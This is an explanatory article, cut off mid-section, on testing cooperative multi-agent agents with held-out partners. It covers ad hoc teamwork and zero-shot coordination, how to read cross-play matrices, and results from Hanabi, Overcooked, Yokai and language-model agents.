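# Testing cooperative agents with held-out partners: how to split, how many partners, and what cross-play matrices show

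## Why cooperative agents are tested with strangers

In cooperative multi-agent learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn to do a task together for a common score. They usually practise with each other, sometimes for billions of steps, until the team scores well. During practice they settle on habits that only they share. This causes problems when one of them has to work with a newcomer, whether a person or an agent from another laboratory, who does not know those habits.

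Cooperative agents can score much lower with strangers than with the partners they trained with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Overcooked V2, a cooking game for two agents. In one kitchen, agents from a standard training method averaged 145 points with their training partners and −81 with agents from other runs of the same method.

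Most intended uses of cooperative agents involve strangers, such as cars from different manufacturers meeting at a junction, or a household assistant working with the person who has just bought it. So researchers test cooperative agents with partners that the agents did not train with.

### Some terms, and a game with three actions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed so far. After each step, the environment gives every agent on a cooperative team the same numerical reward. The return is the total reward over a whole game, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. Because they share a reward, the agents have no conflict of interest, so a bad result comes from poor skill or poor coordination. The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which specifies the possible states of the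 world, what each agent can do and see, how actions change the state, and the shared reward.

In self-play, a policy trains with a fixed team, often copies of itself, and its self-play score is the return it earns with that team. A convention, such as driving on the left rather than the right, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if partners share it.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) includes a small game that shows why cooperative agents are tested with strangers. Two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions, once, and both receive the payoff listed for that pair of actions in a 3×3 table. The ego agent is the one being tested for its ability to cooperate, and the partner is whatever policy the tester pairs it with.

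| | Partner plays action 1 | Partner plays action 2 | Partner plays action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two conventions are perfect here, "both play action 1" and "both play action 2", and each is worth 2. Neither has an advantage under the rules, because swapping the names of the two actions leaves the table unchanged. Which one a self-play run learns therefore depends on its random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Both give the best possible self-play score.

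If one agent from each of two such runs are paired, their conventions match half the time, earning them 2, and clash the other half, earning them −2. Forkel and colleagues point out that the average is 0, while agents that always play action 3 earn 1 with any partner. The training method with the perfect self-play score therefore does worse with strangers than the method that always plays action 3.

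Suppose the partner plays the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Action 1 then earns 2p₁ − 2p₂ + p₃ on average, while action 3 earns the safe 1, which equals p₁ + p₂ + p₃. The difference is p₁ − 3p₂, so the agent gains by giving up the safe 1 for action 1 only if its partner is more than three times as likely to play action 1 as action 2.

The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest possible return with that partner. With a partner that always plays action 1, the best response is action 1, which earns 2. With a partner that always plays action 3, every choice earns 1, so every choice is a best response. A score of 1 is therefore the maximum with the second partner but only half the maximum with the first. In larger games nobody can compute best responses exactly, so researchers approximate them by training an agent with the given partner.

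### Testing an agent and testing a method

Two research problems go by similar descriptions and call for different tests.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that cooperates with unknown partners without prior agreement. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed it as a challenge to the field. The paper's opening example is a group of passers-by who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some of them share no language. The agent has to work with its partners as they are, and they may be old systems that nobody can change any more or the work of other programmers.

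The test follows from the problem. The tester puts together a held-out pool, a set of partners kept out of the ego agent's training and tuning, and takes the average return over that pool. In the notation of *JaxAHT* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of research, the objective is the expected return J(π_e, π_−e), where π_e is the ego agent's policy and π_−e stands for the partners, drawn from a held-out set. Researchers usually draw all partners with equal probability, which makes the objective a plain mean:

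$$J_{\text{AHT}}(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_e, \pi_k)$$

Here K is the number of test partners and π_k is the k-th of them.

In the three-action game, if a pool has three partners that always play action 1 and one that always plays action 2, an ego agent that always plays action 1 scores (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 1, the same as an agent that always plays action 3. The ego agent scores 0 if the pool is split two and two, and 2 if all four partners always play action 1. The agent is the same in all three tests, so an ad hoc teamwork score means little without a description of the pool.

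Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose agents, trained separately, cooperate the first time they meet. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask what learning rule several AI designers should agree to use if their agents will have to interact in situations nobody knows in advance and the designers cannot consult each other about strategy. To test a rule, each designer independently trains a team with it and keeps one agent, and the kept agents then play together.

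Ideally, several independent groups would each write the method from scratch and pair their agents with one another's. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is prohibitively expensive. The standard practice, called inter-seed cross-play, is for one group to run one program several times with different random seeds and pair the agents from different runs.

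An agent can do well on one of these tests without doing well on the other. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers in which two players get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who have never met cannot tell the nine apart, so the sensible rule is for everyone to pull the tenth, which reliably gives them 0.9. In self-play training, each run instead settles on one of the nine, because 1 is more than 0.9.

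*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) considers an ad hoc agent whose partners all come from self-play. The agent's best policy is to pick at random among the nine levers that pay 1, which earns about 0.11 on average. Pulling the 0.9 lever would earn nothing, because none of these partners ever pulls it. Two of these random pickers paired together also average 0.11, whereas two agents from the zero-shot method would earn 0.9. This conflict doesn't appear in the three-action game, because action 3 pays 1 whatever the partner does, while the 0.9 lever pays only if the partner pulls it too.

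The test also depends on what designers may agree on beforehand. Hu and colleagues let them share a learning algorithm but no labels for the actions, so they cannot agree that everyone will pull lever 4. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this version and found that an optimal method still has to break some ties arbitrarily, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They proposed a stricter reading in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. By that standard, runs of one program that differ only in their seed are not very independent of each other, which makes them poor substitutes for strangers.

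The two problems overlap in the literature. Some papers on zero-shot coordination also report results against a held-out pool, so it is worth checking which test a given number comes from.

### From pick-up soccer to the held-out pool

The 2010 challenge paper came with a test procedure, and later protocols still resemble it. It compares two candidate agents using a pool of potential teammates, all of them competent in the sense that each belongs to at least one team from the pool that reaches a minimum score on every task. The tester then repeats the following steps:

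1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool that is good enough to reach the minimum score.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put one candidate in the empty place and record the score, then do the same with the other candidate.

Stone and colleagues judge the candidate with the higher total to be the better ad hoc team player, but only for that domain and that set of teammates. Both candidates fill the same gap in the same team on the same task, so neither can benefit from an easier task or better teammates. The minimum score ensures that the original team could do the task before the tester removed a member, which makes it harder to blame the teammates for a failure.

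The procedure can be applied to the three-action game with a minimum score of 2 and a pool of two agents that always play action 1 and two that always play action 2. Only the matched pairs qualify as teams. A candidate that always plays action 1 then averages 0, and one that always plays action 3 averages 1.

Stone and colleagues also proposed a field trial at RoboCup, the yearly robot soccer championship, in which robots would play with unfamiliar teammates, as people routinely do in pick-up games. The trial began three years later. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the games of 2013 to 2015, in which 30 organisations made 56 entries and played 38 games. Every team in this league uses the same model of humanoid robot, so teams compete mostly on software. In 2014 and 2015 all ten robots on the field came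 from different organisations. The organisers announced the line-ups as late as they could, sometimes half an hour before a match, and told participants not to coordinate in advance.

Scoring was hard because goal difference depends heavily on luck and on a robot's teammates, and real robots cannot play enough games to even that out. Each robot played about six to eight games a year. The organisers therefore added human judges, who in 2013 marked each robot from 0 (ignored its teammates) to 10 (an excellent teammate), with instructions to disregard individual skill.

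In *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine and Stone (2017) used a simulated version of the competition to measure how much luck was involved. The ten entrants of 2015 had played eight games at the event. MacAlpine and Stone ran every possible division of these entrants into teams ten times, for a total of 1,260 games. The entrant that had come second at RoboCup, with an average goal difference of +1.125, dropped to seventh, with −0.361.

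Even with more games, a skilled soccer agent can still win despite being a bad teammate. MacAlpine and Stone showed this with agents that differed only in top walking speed and teamwork. The bad teammates ran for the ball even when an unfamiliar teammate was closer to it. Over another 1,260 games, the fastest bad teammate averaged +0.109, while a good teammate with 70 per cent of its speed averaged +0.017. When the researchers subtracted the result predicted from each agent's skill alone, the order reversed, with the faster agent at −0.074 and the slower one at +0.135. This subtraction stopped working with a wider range of speeds, so they had to add a correction calibrated on agents whose teamwork they knew to be the same.

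Current work on learned agents most often starts from a version of the test first used with the card game Hanabi. Two to five players build five coloured stacks of cards in order from 1 to 5, and each player sees everyone's hand except their own. Players can give a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. A perfect game scores 25. There are too few hints to describe every card, so good players rely on conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found one trained agent that used colour hints to mark a card its partner could throw away, and another that used them to mark a card its partner should play. If those two agents played together, they would probably misread each other's colour hints, so one would throw away cards it should play and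 the other would play cards it should throw away.

For play with strangers, Bard and colleagues recommended this protocol:

- The test partners come from a held-out pool with diverse strategies, either hand-written or learned by self-play.
- Before each trial, the ego agent receives ten games, chosen at random, that the test partner's own team has played among themselves.
- The ego agent then takes one random seat in that team for a single game, after which the tester wipes its memory.
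- Each held-out team gets at least 1,000 trials, which between them use at least 100 different sets of sample games.
- The report gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores, next to those of the held-out team playing by itself.

They also asked for a table of the held-out teams' scores with each other, to check that the pool is diverse. In games with three or more players, one pool agent fills all the other seats. Otherwise, two pool agents might fail to coordinate with each other, and the ego agent's score would drop for a failure it didn't cause.

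The ten sample games greatly change what the test can measure. In the three-action game, an agent that knows nothing about its partner and faces a pool split evenly between action 1 and action 2 can do no better than the safe payoff of 1. A single recorded game between two players of action 1 reveals their convention, and an agent able to use that information earns 2. The self-play baseline only provides a reference for judging a newcomer's score. If a team scores 12 by itself, a newcomer who scores 11 with it has done well.

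The first experiment did not follow the whole protocol. Bard and colleagues paired eleven learned agents, most of which scored above 20 with their own partners. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, in some cases almost to zero. None of these agents could use sample games, so the experiment measured only whether their fixed conventions happened to be compatible. An attempt to include a hand-written bot failed. It crashed in every game because its learned partner made moves that the bot's programmer had assumed nobody would make.

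### The other test games

Three more games recur in this literature. Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked in 2019 to study cooperation between people and AI. In it, two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. The difficulty depends on the layout. In some kitchens the cooks get in each other's way, and in others neither can finish a dish alone. Some layouts in a later version, Overcooked V2, require the cooks to work out a convention while they play.

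In Level-Based Foraging, which is simpler, agents move around a grid and collect food. Some items need the combined strength of more than one agent, so partners have to choose the same item at the same time. Some of the hand-written test partners in *JaxAHT* visit the food in a fixed order, some go for it greedily, and some wait for their partner to commit.

Yokai is a card game about what other players know. The players must group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint, which may be ambiguous. Ending the game early raises the score, but the players forfeit it if the groups are wrong. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* because the best methods had become nearly perfect at inter-seed cross-play in Hanabi. In Yokai, the same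 methods still did clearly worse with strangers. Later in 2026, Chirra and colleagues had language models write Yokai policies as computer programs. On the nine-card game with perfect memory, their best model's programs averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 7.3 with programs from other runs. The best earlier method averaged 4.8 with partners from other runs.

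## Reading a cross-play matrix

Averages like the Yokai programs' 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 with other runs come from a larger table of scores, the cross-play matrix. Two methods with the same averages can have very different matrices. To make one, researchers list some policies down the side and some along the top, have every pair play many games, and record each pair's mean return in the cell where they meet. Papers usually print the matrix as a coloured grid, with bright cells for high returns and dark cells for low ones.

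### Entries, averages and the gap

Suppose a researcher runs one training method S times on a two-player game. Run number i produces a policy for the first seat, π_i¹, and a policy for the second seat, π_i², though often a single network plays both. The entry in row i and column j is the return J that run i's first-seat policy earns with run j's second-seat policy:

$$X_{ij} = J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

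The order matters because one player may move first, or the two players may have different roles. To get a single cross-play score for two runs, researchers pair their agents in both orders and average the scores, ½(X_ij + X_ji).

On the diagonal, where i = j, both policies come from the same run, so these entries are self-play scores. Everywhere else, policies from different runs meet. Wolski and colleagues write the two averages as

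$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} X_{ii} \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} X_{ij}$$

The gap between self-play and cross-play is the mean self-play score minus the mean cross-play score. The off-diagonal entries include every pair in both seatings, so averaging each pair's two seatings first does not change the cross-play mean.

Here is the matrix for four policies in the three-action game, two of which happen to have learned the same convention:

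| | always 1 | always 1 | always 2 | always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| always 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| always 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| always 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal mean is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75. The other twelve entries add up to 2, so the off-diagonal mean is about 0.17 and the gap is about 1.58.

Averaging each row without its diagonal entry gives 0.33 for each "always 1" policy, −1 for "always 2", and 1 for "always 3". So the policy with the lowest self-play score is the best partner for the others. A row's average also depends on which other policies the researcher included. The game treats actions 1 and 2 identically, but "always 1" scores higher than "always 2" only because the table contains a second copy of it. Without that copy, both would average −0.5.

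### Three tables with the same name

Researchers use the name "cross-play matrix" for three tables that answer different questions.

| What the researcher pairs | Question | What the diagonal holds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one method with each other | Do separate runs of this method cooperate? | Self-play scores |
| Runs of several methods with each other | Do agents from this method cooperate with agents from other methods? | Self-play scores |
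| Test partners (rows) with a best response to each (columns) | Do these partners need different responses? | Each partner with the agent trained for it |

Agents trained with one method can score higher with other methods' agents than with each other. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three standard methods, IQL, VDN and SAD. They then ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 possible pairings. The VDN agents averaged 7.70 with each other and 9.97 with the IQL and SAD agents. The SAD agents did better with each other, averaging 14.12, than with the IQL and VDN agents, where they averaged 11.32. Yu and colleagues point out that pairing runs of one method is easy and objective but gives no information about how its agents do with those from other methods. Adding other methods helps,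 but the ones a researcher includes may not represent the rest, so the average can be biased.

In these two tables, a bright diagonal on a dark background is a bad sign, because it means that the agents cooperate only with their training partners. In the table of test partners against best responses, researchers want this pattern, because it means that each partner needs its own response and an ego agent can't pass the test by playing the same way with all of them. In the three-action game, "always 1" and "always 2" need different responses, but every response in the table scores 1 with "always 3".

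*JaxAHT* includes cross-play matrices for its own test partners. Scores are mostly highest on the diagonal, but they are also high in some off-diagonal blocks, especially among partners trained by the same method. Those partners behave similarly, so a pool with many of them is less diverse than its size suggests.

A dark off-diagonal cell has two possible causes here. The partners may follow different conventions, or the best response may be so brittle that it fails after any small change in its partner's behaviour. To check, *JaxAHT* trained a classifier to recognise each partner and its best response from recordings of their play. In one Overcooked kitchen, the recordings fell into largely separate groups. That is evidence of different behaviour, though a classifier trained to tell pairs apart can also pick up differences that have no effect on cooperation.

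Sometimes an off-diagonal cell is brighter than the diagonal cell in the same row, which means an agent trained for a different partner did better with that row's partner than the supposed best response did. *JaxAHT* then raises its estimate of the best score achievable with that partner.

### Patterns and their rival explanations

The usual explanation for a bright diagonal in a cross-play matrix of trained agents is private conventions. The game Cat & Dog is a simple example. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets Bob see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5. Either convention, "light on means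 cat" or "light on means dog", earns 10 if the players share it and loses 10 if they don't. Removing the wall reliably earns a net 5.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play this game in pairs, ten games per cell. They told the models in the prompts that the aim was to score well with other agents. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on means cat", which worked with a copy of itself but worked badly with other models. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 as Bob read the light as "dog" and called that the natural convention. Average scores with other models were well below the safe 5. When the researchers added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall and earned 5.

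The diagonal means something slightly different for these agents because nobody trained the two copies together, so a model can fail to coordinate even with itself. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 playing Alice went from removing the wall in about 75 per cent of games to about 5 per cent, and instead turned the light on whichever animal it saw. Newer models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

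A bright diagonal can also appear when policies lack practice with unfamiliar situations, even if their conventions don't clash. A new partner can take the game into situations that a policy never met in training, and Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that neural networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. In Overcooked, a cook whose training partner always kept out of the way might never have learned what to do when someone blocks the path.

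The scores alone can't separate these two causes. Yu and colleagues measured how often a test partner would choose the same action as the agent's training partner, and found that cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for their three methods. But a partner who acts differently both breaks conventions and creates unfamiliar situations, so both explanations predict this result. Hayler and colleagues used tiny games partly for this reason, since an agent playing Cat & Dog can meet hardly any unfamiliar situations.

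Bright blocks usually mean that several policies share a convention. The two "always 1" policies above form a block of four cells that all contain 2. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses this idea to identify conventions from the cross-play matrix of its training population. It counts two policies as compatible if they earn a high return together, however they behave. A policy can belong to more than one convention, because an adaptive agent may play whichever one its partner uses. Such an agent's row would be bright across several blocks.

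The order of rows affects what a reader sees, since a block is visible only if its members stand next to each other. Ni and colleagues find the groups by calculation instead. They define the similarity of two runs A and B as

$$s(A,B) = \frac{X_{AB} + X_{BA}}{X_{AA} + X_{BB}}$$

and give the table of similarities to a clustering algorithm, which also chooses the number of groups. In the three-action game, the two "always 1" policies have similarity 1, "always 1" and "always 2" have −1, and "always 3" has 0.67 with each of the others. The formula has a weakness with bad policies. Two agents that each score 1 out of a possible 20 with themselves, and also 1 with each other, get a similarity of 1 even if they fail in completely different ways. A block in the similarity table may therefore be a group of failures, so it is worth looking at the raw returns too.

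Agents can also form a block because their designs have a common origin. In *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games Hanabi*, Jeon and Kim (2023) compared six hand-written Hanabi agents with eleven learned ones. All fifteen pairs of different hand-written agents scored at least as high as the weaker agent did when paired with itself. No hand-written agent reached 8 points with a learned one. Five of the six hand-written agents have the same two rules for playing safe cards and discarding, so their compatibility is not very surprising.

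If one policy's whole row and column are dark, its diagonal entry can help show whether it is incompetent or only fails with other partners. The eleven learned agents in Jeon and Kim's study mostly scored above 10 with one another, but agent 7 failed with all the others. It scored 19.58 with itself, close to the others' self-play scores of about 20, so it could clearly play Hanabi. The researchers compared which actions the agents preferred in about 86,000 recorded situations and found that agent 7 had learned an unusual convention, with preferences unlike those of the other agents.

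If the diagonal entry is dark too, incompetence is the better explanation, and the policy's scores are little evidence about conventions either way. Wolski and colleagues trained 22 versions of one method in Yokai and, for this reason, excluded from their comparison the eleven whose average self-play score was below 5. One of the remaining versions still had three noticeably weak runs out of eight, and 18 of the 28 possible pairs of runs include at least one of those three.

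Sometimes a policy's row is bright and its matching column is dark, which means it plays one seat well with strangers and the other badly. Forkel and colleagues found runs like this in their version of Cat & Dog, where removing the wall subtracts 3 from the return and leaves a safe 7. These runs had an Alice who removed the wall and a Bob who, if he saw a light signal instead, still guessed by an arbitrary convention. When such a run is paired with one that signals the opposite way, the Alice who removes the wall earns 7 with the other run's Bob, while the Alice who signals loses 10 with this run's Bob. The average over the two seats is −1.5, which hides that one arrangement is safe.

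If scores are high everywhere in the matrix, the method might produce compatible agents, or the task might be so easy that any competent policy can work with any other without conventions. Results from other methods on the same game help decide between these explanations. If another method scores high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, the game does allow incompatible conventions, and the method with uniformly high scores has avoided them.

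How high the scores are matters as well as how even they are. With one group of settings in Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues got 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play, so there was no gap, but good pairs score above 24. In the three-action game, a matrix of "always 3" policies would also show no gap, with every pair getting 1, half the best possible return. In that game, though, 1 is the most that strangers can count on.

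### What the mean hides

Cross-play scores often fall into separate clusters. Wolski and colleagues observed this in Yokai, and Treutlein and colleagues give a simple example of how it happens. Robots that meet head-on learn in self-play to swerve either left or right, so when robots from different runs are paired, half of the pairs crash. The average score lies between the score for crashing and the score for passing safely, and no pair actually gets it.

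Clusters also make the average unstable when there are few runs. Suppose four self-play runs of the three-action game are each equally likely to settle on action 1 or action 2:

| How the four runs divide | Probability | Off-diagonal mean |
|---|---|---|
| All four learn the same action | 1/8 | 2 |
| Three learn one action and one learns the other | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two learn each action | 3/8 | −0.67 |

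The average over many experiments is 0, as it should be. But one experiment in eight would produce a perfect table, with no gap, even though the method's runs clash half the time. Having twelve entries doesn't correct for this, because they all come from the same four runs, which also complicates their error bars.

### The Other-Play matrices

Hu and colleagues made the cross-play matrix familiar in 2020 with their paper on Other-Play, a training method meant to prevent conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi, Other-Play shuffles the colour names separately for each player in every training game. A pair then can't agree that a blue hint means "play your first card", because one player's blue may be the other player's red.

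Hu and colleagues started from SAD, which was the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. They tested it with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra training task (AUX) in which the agent predicts whether its cards can be played or discarded. They trained twelve agents for each of the four variants, using four network designs with three seeds each. Every pair played 10,000 games, and the matrix shows the first mover on one axis and the second on the other. They also recalculated each cross-play mean after removing the worst agent.

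| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Judged by self-play scores alone, the four methods look equally good. In the grids, plain SAD has a bright diagonal and is dark almost everywhere else, which means its agents score well with themselves but poorly with almost all other partners. With Other-Play added, the three agents with the simplest network cooperate almost perfectly with one another, and scores drop as the networks become more complicated.

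The worst agents' average scores with their partners can be worked out from the last column. A table of twelve agents has 132 off-diagonal entries, and removing one agent deletes 22 of them. For the means to change as they did, the worst agents in SAD + Other-Play and SAD + AUX must each have averaged about half a point with the other eleven. In the variant with both additions, the worst agent averaged about 20. The self-play scores within each variant were nearly identical, so these outliers were competent players with their own conventions.

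Hu and colleagues found that one such agent, the worst partner of their best SAD + Other-Play agent, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so it survived Other-Play's colour shuffling, which did remove the conventions it was designed to remove.

Later results for Other-Play are less favourable. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, adding it lowered the average within-method cross-play score for all three methods, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. The 14.12 for SAD without Other-Play is also far above the 2.52 in the 2020 table. Yu and colleagues' ten agents differed only in seed, while the 2020 agents also differed in network design, which may explain part of the gap.

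### Closing the gap in Hanabi by keeping agents undecided

Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the Hanabi gap with a much simpler change. They used independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent gradually adjusts its own policy towards actions that raise the shared reward. Such methods usually include a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The entropy coefficient sets the weight of this bonus. Researchers had mostly kept it low, but Forkel and colleagues raised it. After training, they made each policy greedy, so that it always takes its most probable action.

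| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a method designed specifically for coordinating with strangers. The self-play score fell by only 0.03 points.

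The rows of this table are not directly comparable. In games with more than two players, Forkel and colleagues fill every seat from a different run, so a four-player game combines four agents that did not train together. One agent's unusual convention can then spoil the game for all four. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues instead recommended adding one new agent to a team that already works well together. The four-player figures also come from only four runs, so every game uses the same four agents in a different seating order.

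The low-entropy score for two players is uncertain as well. In an appendix, another batch of four runs with the same listed settings averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. A second batch with the higher entropy coefficient scored 24.48, almost the same as the first. So the evidence that high entropy works in two-player Hanabi is solid, but how much it improves cross-play depends heavily on which four low-entropy runs it is compared with.

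The entropy bonus helps because it can stop a run of the three-action game from settling on a convention. Early in training, one agent happens to choose action 1 slightly more often. Its partner then gets slightly more reward from action 1 than from action 2, so it starts to favour action 1 too, and each agent strengthens the other's preference. The bonus pushes both agents back towards choosing all three actions equally often. If it is strong enough, the preference disappears before it becomes a convention.

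Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this kind has an entropy threshold. Above it, training ends at the same policy from every starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof assumes idealised training, with a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation and exact, infinitely small steps. They extended the result to ordinary noisy steps in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew that part after finding a mistake. Support for the result in neural networks comes from experiments.

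In the three-action game, the threshold lies between 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.2, solving their equation for the end of training gives a policy that plays action 3 about 44 per cent of the time and actions 1 and 2 about 28 per cent each. Two such agents average only 0.69 because they still choose largely at random. When both act greedily, they always play action 3 and earn 1.

The greedy step picks the right action here because, at the end of training, one action is more likely than another exactly when it would earn more with the current, still undecided partner. If that partner plays actions 1 and 2 equally often, the gains and losses from playing action 1 cancel out, leaving only the 1 it earns whenever the partner plays action 3. Action 3 earns 1 every time, so it is the most likely action.

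PPO has another setting that can undo the effect, which controls how much weight it gives to a learned estimate of how well the rest of the game will go. This estimate can be slightly biased towards one of two equivalent options, which is enough to start a convention. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05 but much more weight on the estimate, cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi fell to 7.94, while self-play scores stayed at 24.43.

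The method also fails when the best option for strangers works only with a reliable partner. Suppose a game has three actions, and matching on action 1 or on action 2 earns 3, matching on action 3 earns 2, and anything else earns nothing. Strangers should both play action 3. But with a partner who chooses almost at random, action 1 earns about 1 on average and action 3 only about 0.67. The greedy step therefore chooses between actions 1 and 2, and the agents average 1.5 instead of 2. Similarly, if removing the wall in Cat & Dog lowers the return by 8, Alice can still safely get 2 by removing it when Bob names the animal in front of him. But an Alice trained with a half-random Bob learns to end the game for 1 instead.

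Yokai seems to have this problem on a larger scale. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when Forkel and colleagues raised the bonus coefficient so high that the agents could no longer learn the game effectively. Making the agents greedy afterwards had restored the scores in Hanabi and Overcooked, but it did not in Yokai. The researchers acknowledge that other training settings might do better, but their results suggest that in Yokai, a bonus strong enough to close the gap leaves agents unable to coordinate at all.

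## What counts as a held-out partner

Most of the cross-play scores above come from agents that one group trained with one program, changing little besides the random seed. These agents never trained together, so they count as held-out partners for one another. A hand-written bot from another laboratory also counts, although it differs from them much more. A partner is held out if it was kept out of training and tuning, regardless of how much it differs from the partners the ego agent trained with.

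The similarity measure that Yu and colleagues used in Hanabi, mentioned above, puts a number on this difference. Of the n decisions that the test partner makes in games with the ego agent, it is the share in which the training partner would have chosen the same action:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_{\text{test}}(\tau_i) = \pi_{\text{train}}(\tau_i)\right]$$

Here τ_i is everything the test partner has seen and done up to its i-th decision, and the bracket equals 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. In the three-action game, two "always 1" policies from different seeds have a similarity of 1. An agent that trained with one and is tested with the other faces the same policy again, even though the test partner is formally held out.

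A low similarity doesn't always mean a low score. "Always 2" and "always 3" both have a similarity of 0 to "always 1", but an agent that has learned to play action 1 earns −2 with the first and 1 with the second.

### Degrees of separation

Readers of a paper usually know only how the researchers made the partners. The table lists ways that training and test partners may differ, roughly from smallest to largest.

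| What differs | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Separate runs of this program work together |
| Checkpoint or skill level | The agent copes with weaker or less finished versions of familiar partners |
| Implementation | Groups that write the same method independently could pair their agents |
| Training algorithm | The agent works with agents from the other algorithms in the pool |
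| Origin (learned, hand-written, derived from human play) | The agent works with partners that got their habits in a different way |

Chirra and colleagues describe a high score between seeds as necessary but not sufficient for cooperating with outside partners. If a method's own runs can't cooperate with each other, there is little reason to expect them to do better with outsiders, but even runs that cooperate well with each other may fail with outsiders.

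Checkpoints are copies of a policy saved at different points in training, and they provide partners of different skill for little extra compute. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) trained populations of 24 test partners for each of five kitchens and included copies saved at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the final return.

Such partners vary in competence, but testing with the weak ones may show little about whether an agent can recognise conventions. An early checkpoint in the three-action game plays each action about a third of the time. With that partner, action 1 earns 1/3 on average and action 3 earns 1, so action 3 is the best response whichever convention the partner would have learned later. A good score with early checkpoints shows that the agent can tolerate an unreliable partner, but the agent could get that score without recognising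 any convention.

Skilled partners can be harder to work with. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, divided its Overcooked test partners at the median self-play score and compared each tested agent's return with that of a best response to the same partner. By this measure, existing methods did worse with the more skilled half, a weakness that an average over all skill levels can hide. Training with a larger population of partners also helped less with that half, possibly because the populations contained too few different kinds of expert.

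### The same method, written differently

Zero-shot coordination is supposed to work between groups that agree on a method and then write their own programs. Wolski and colleagues tested this in 2026 by simulating several groups with many variants of one program. All the variants used Other-Play in Yokai, with independent PPO as the underlying learning algorithm.

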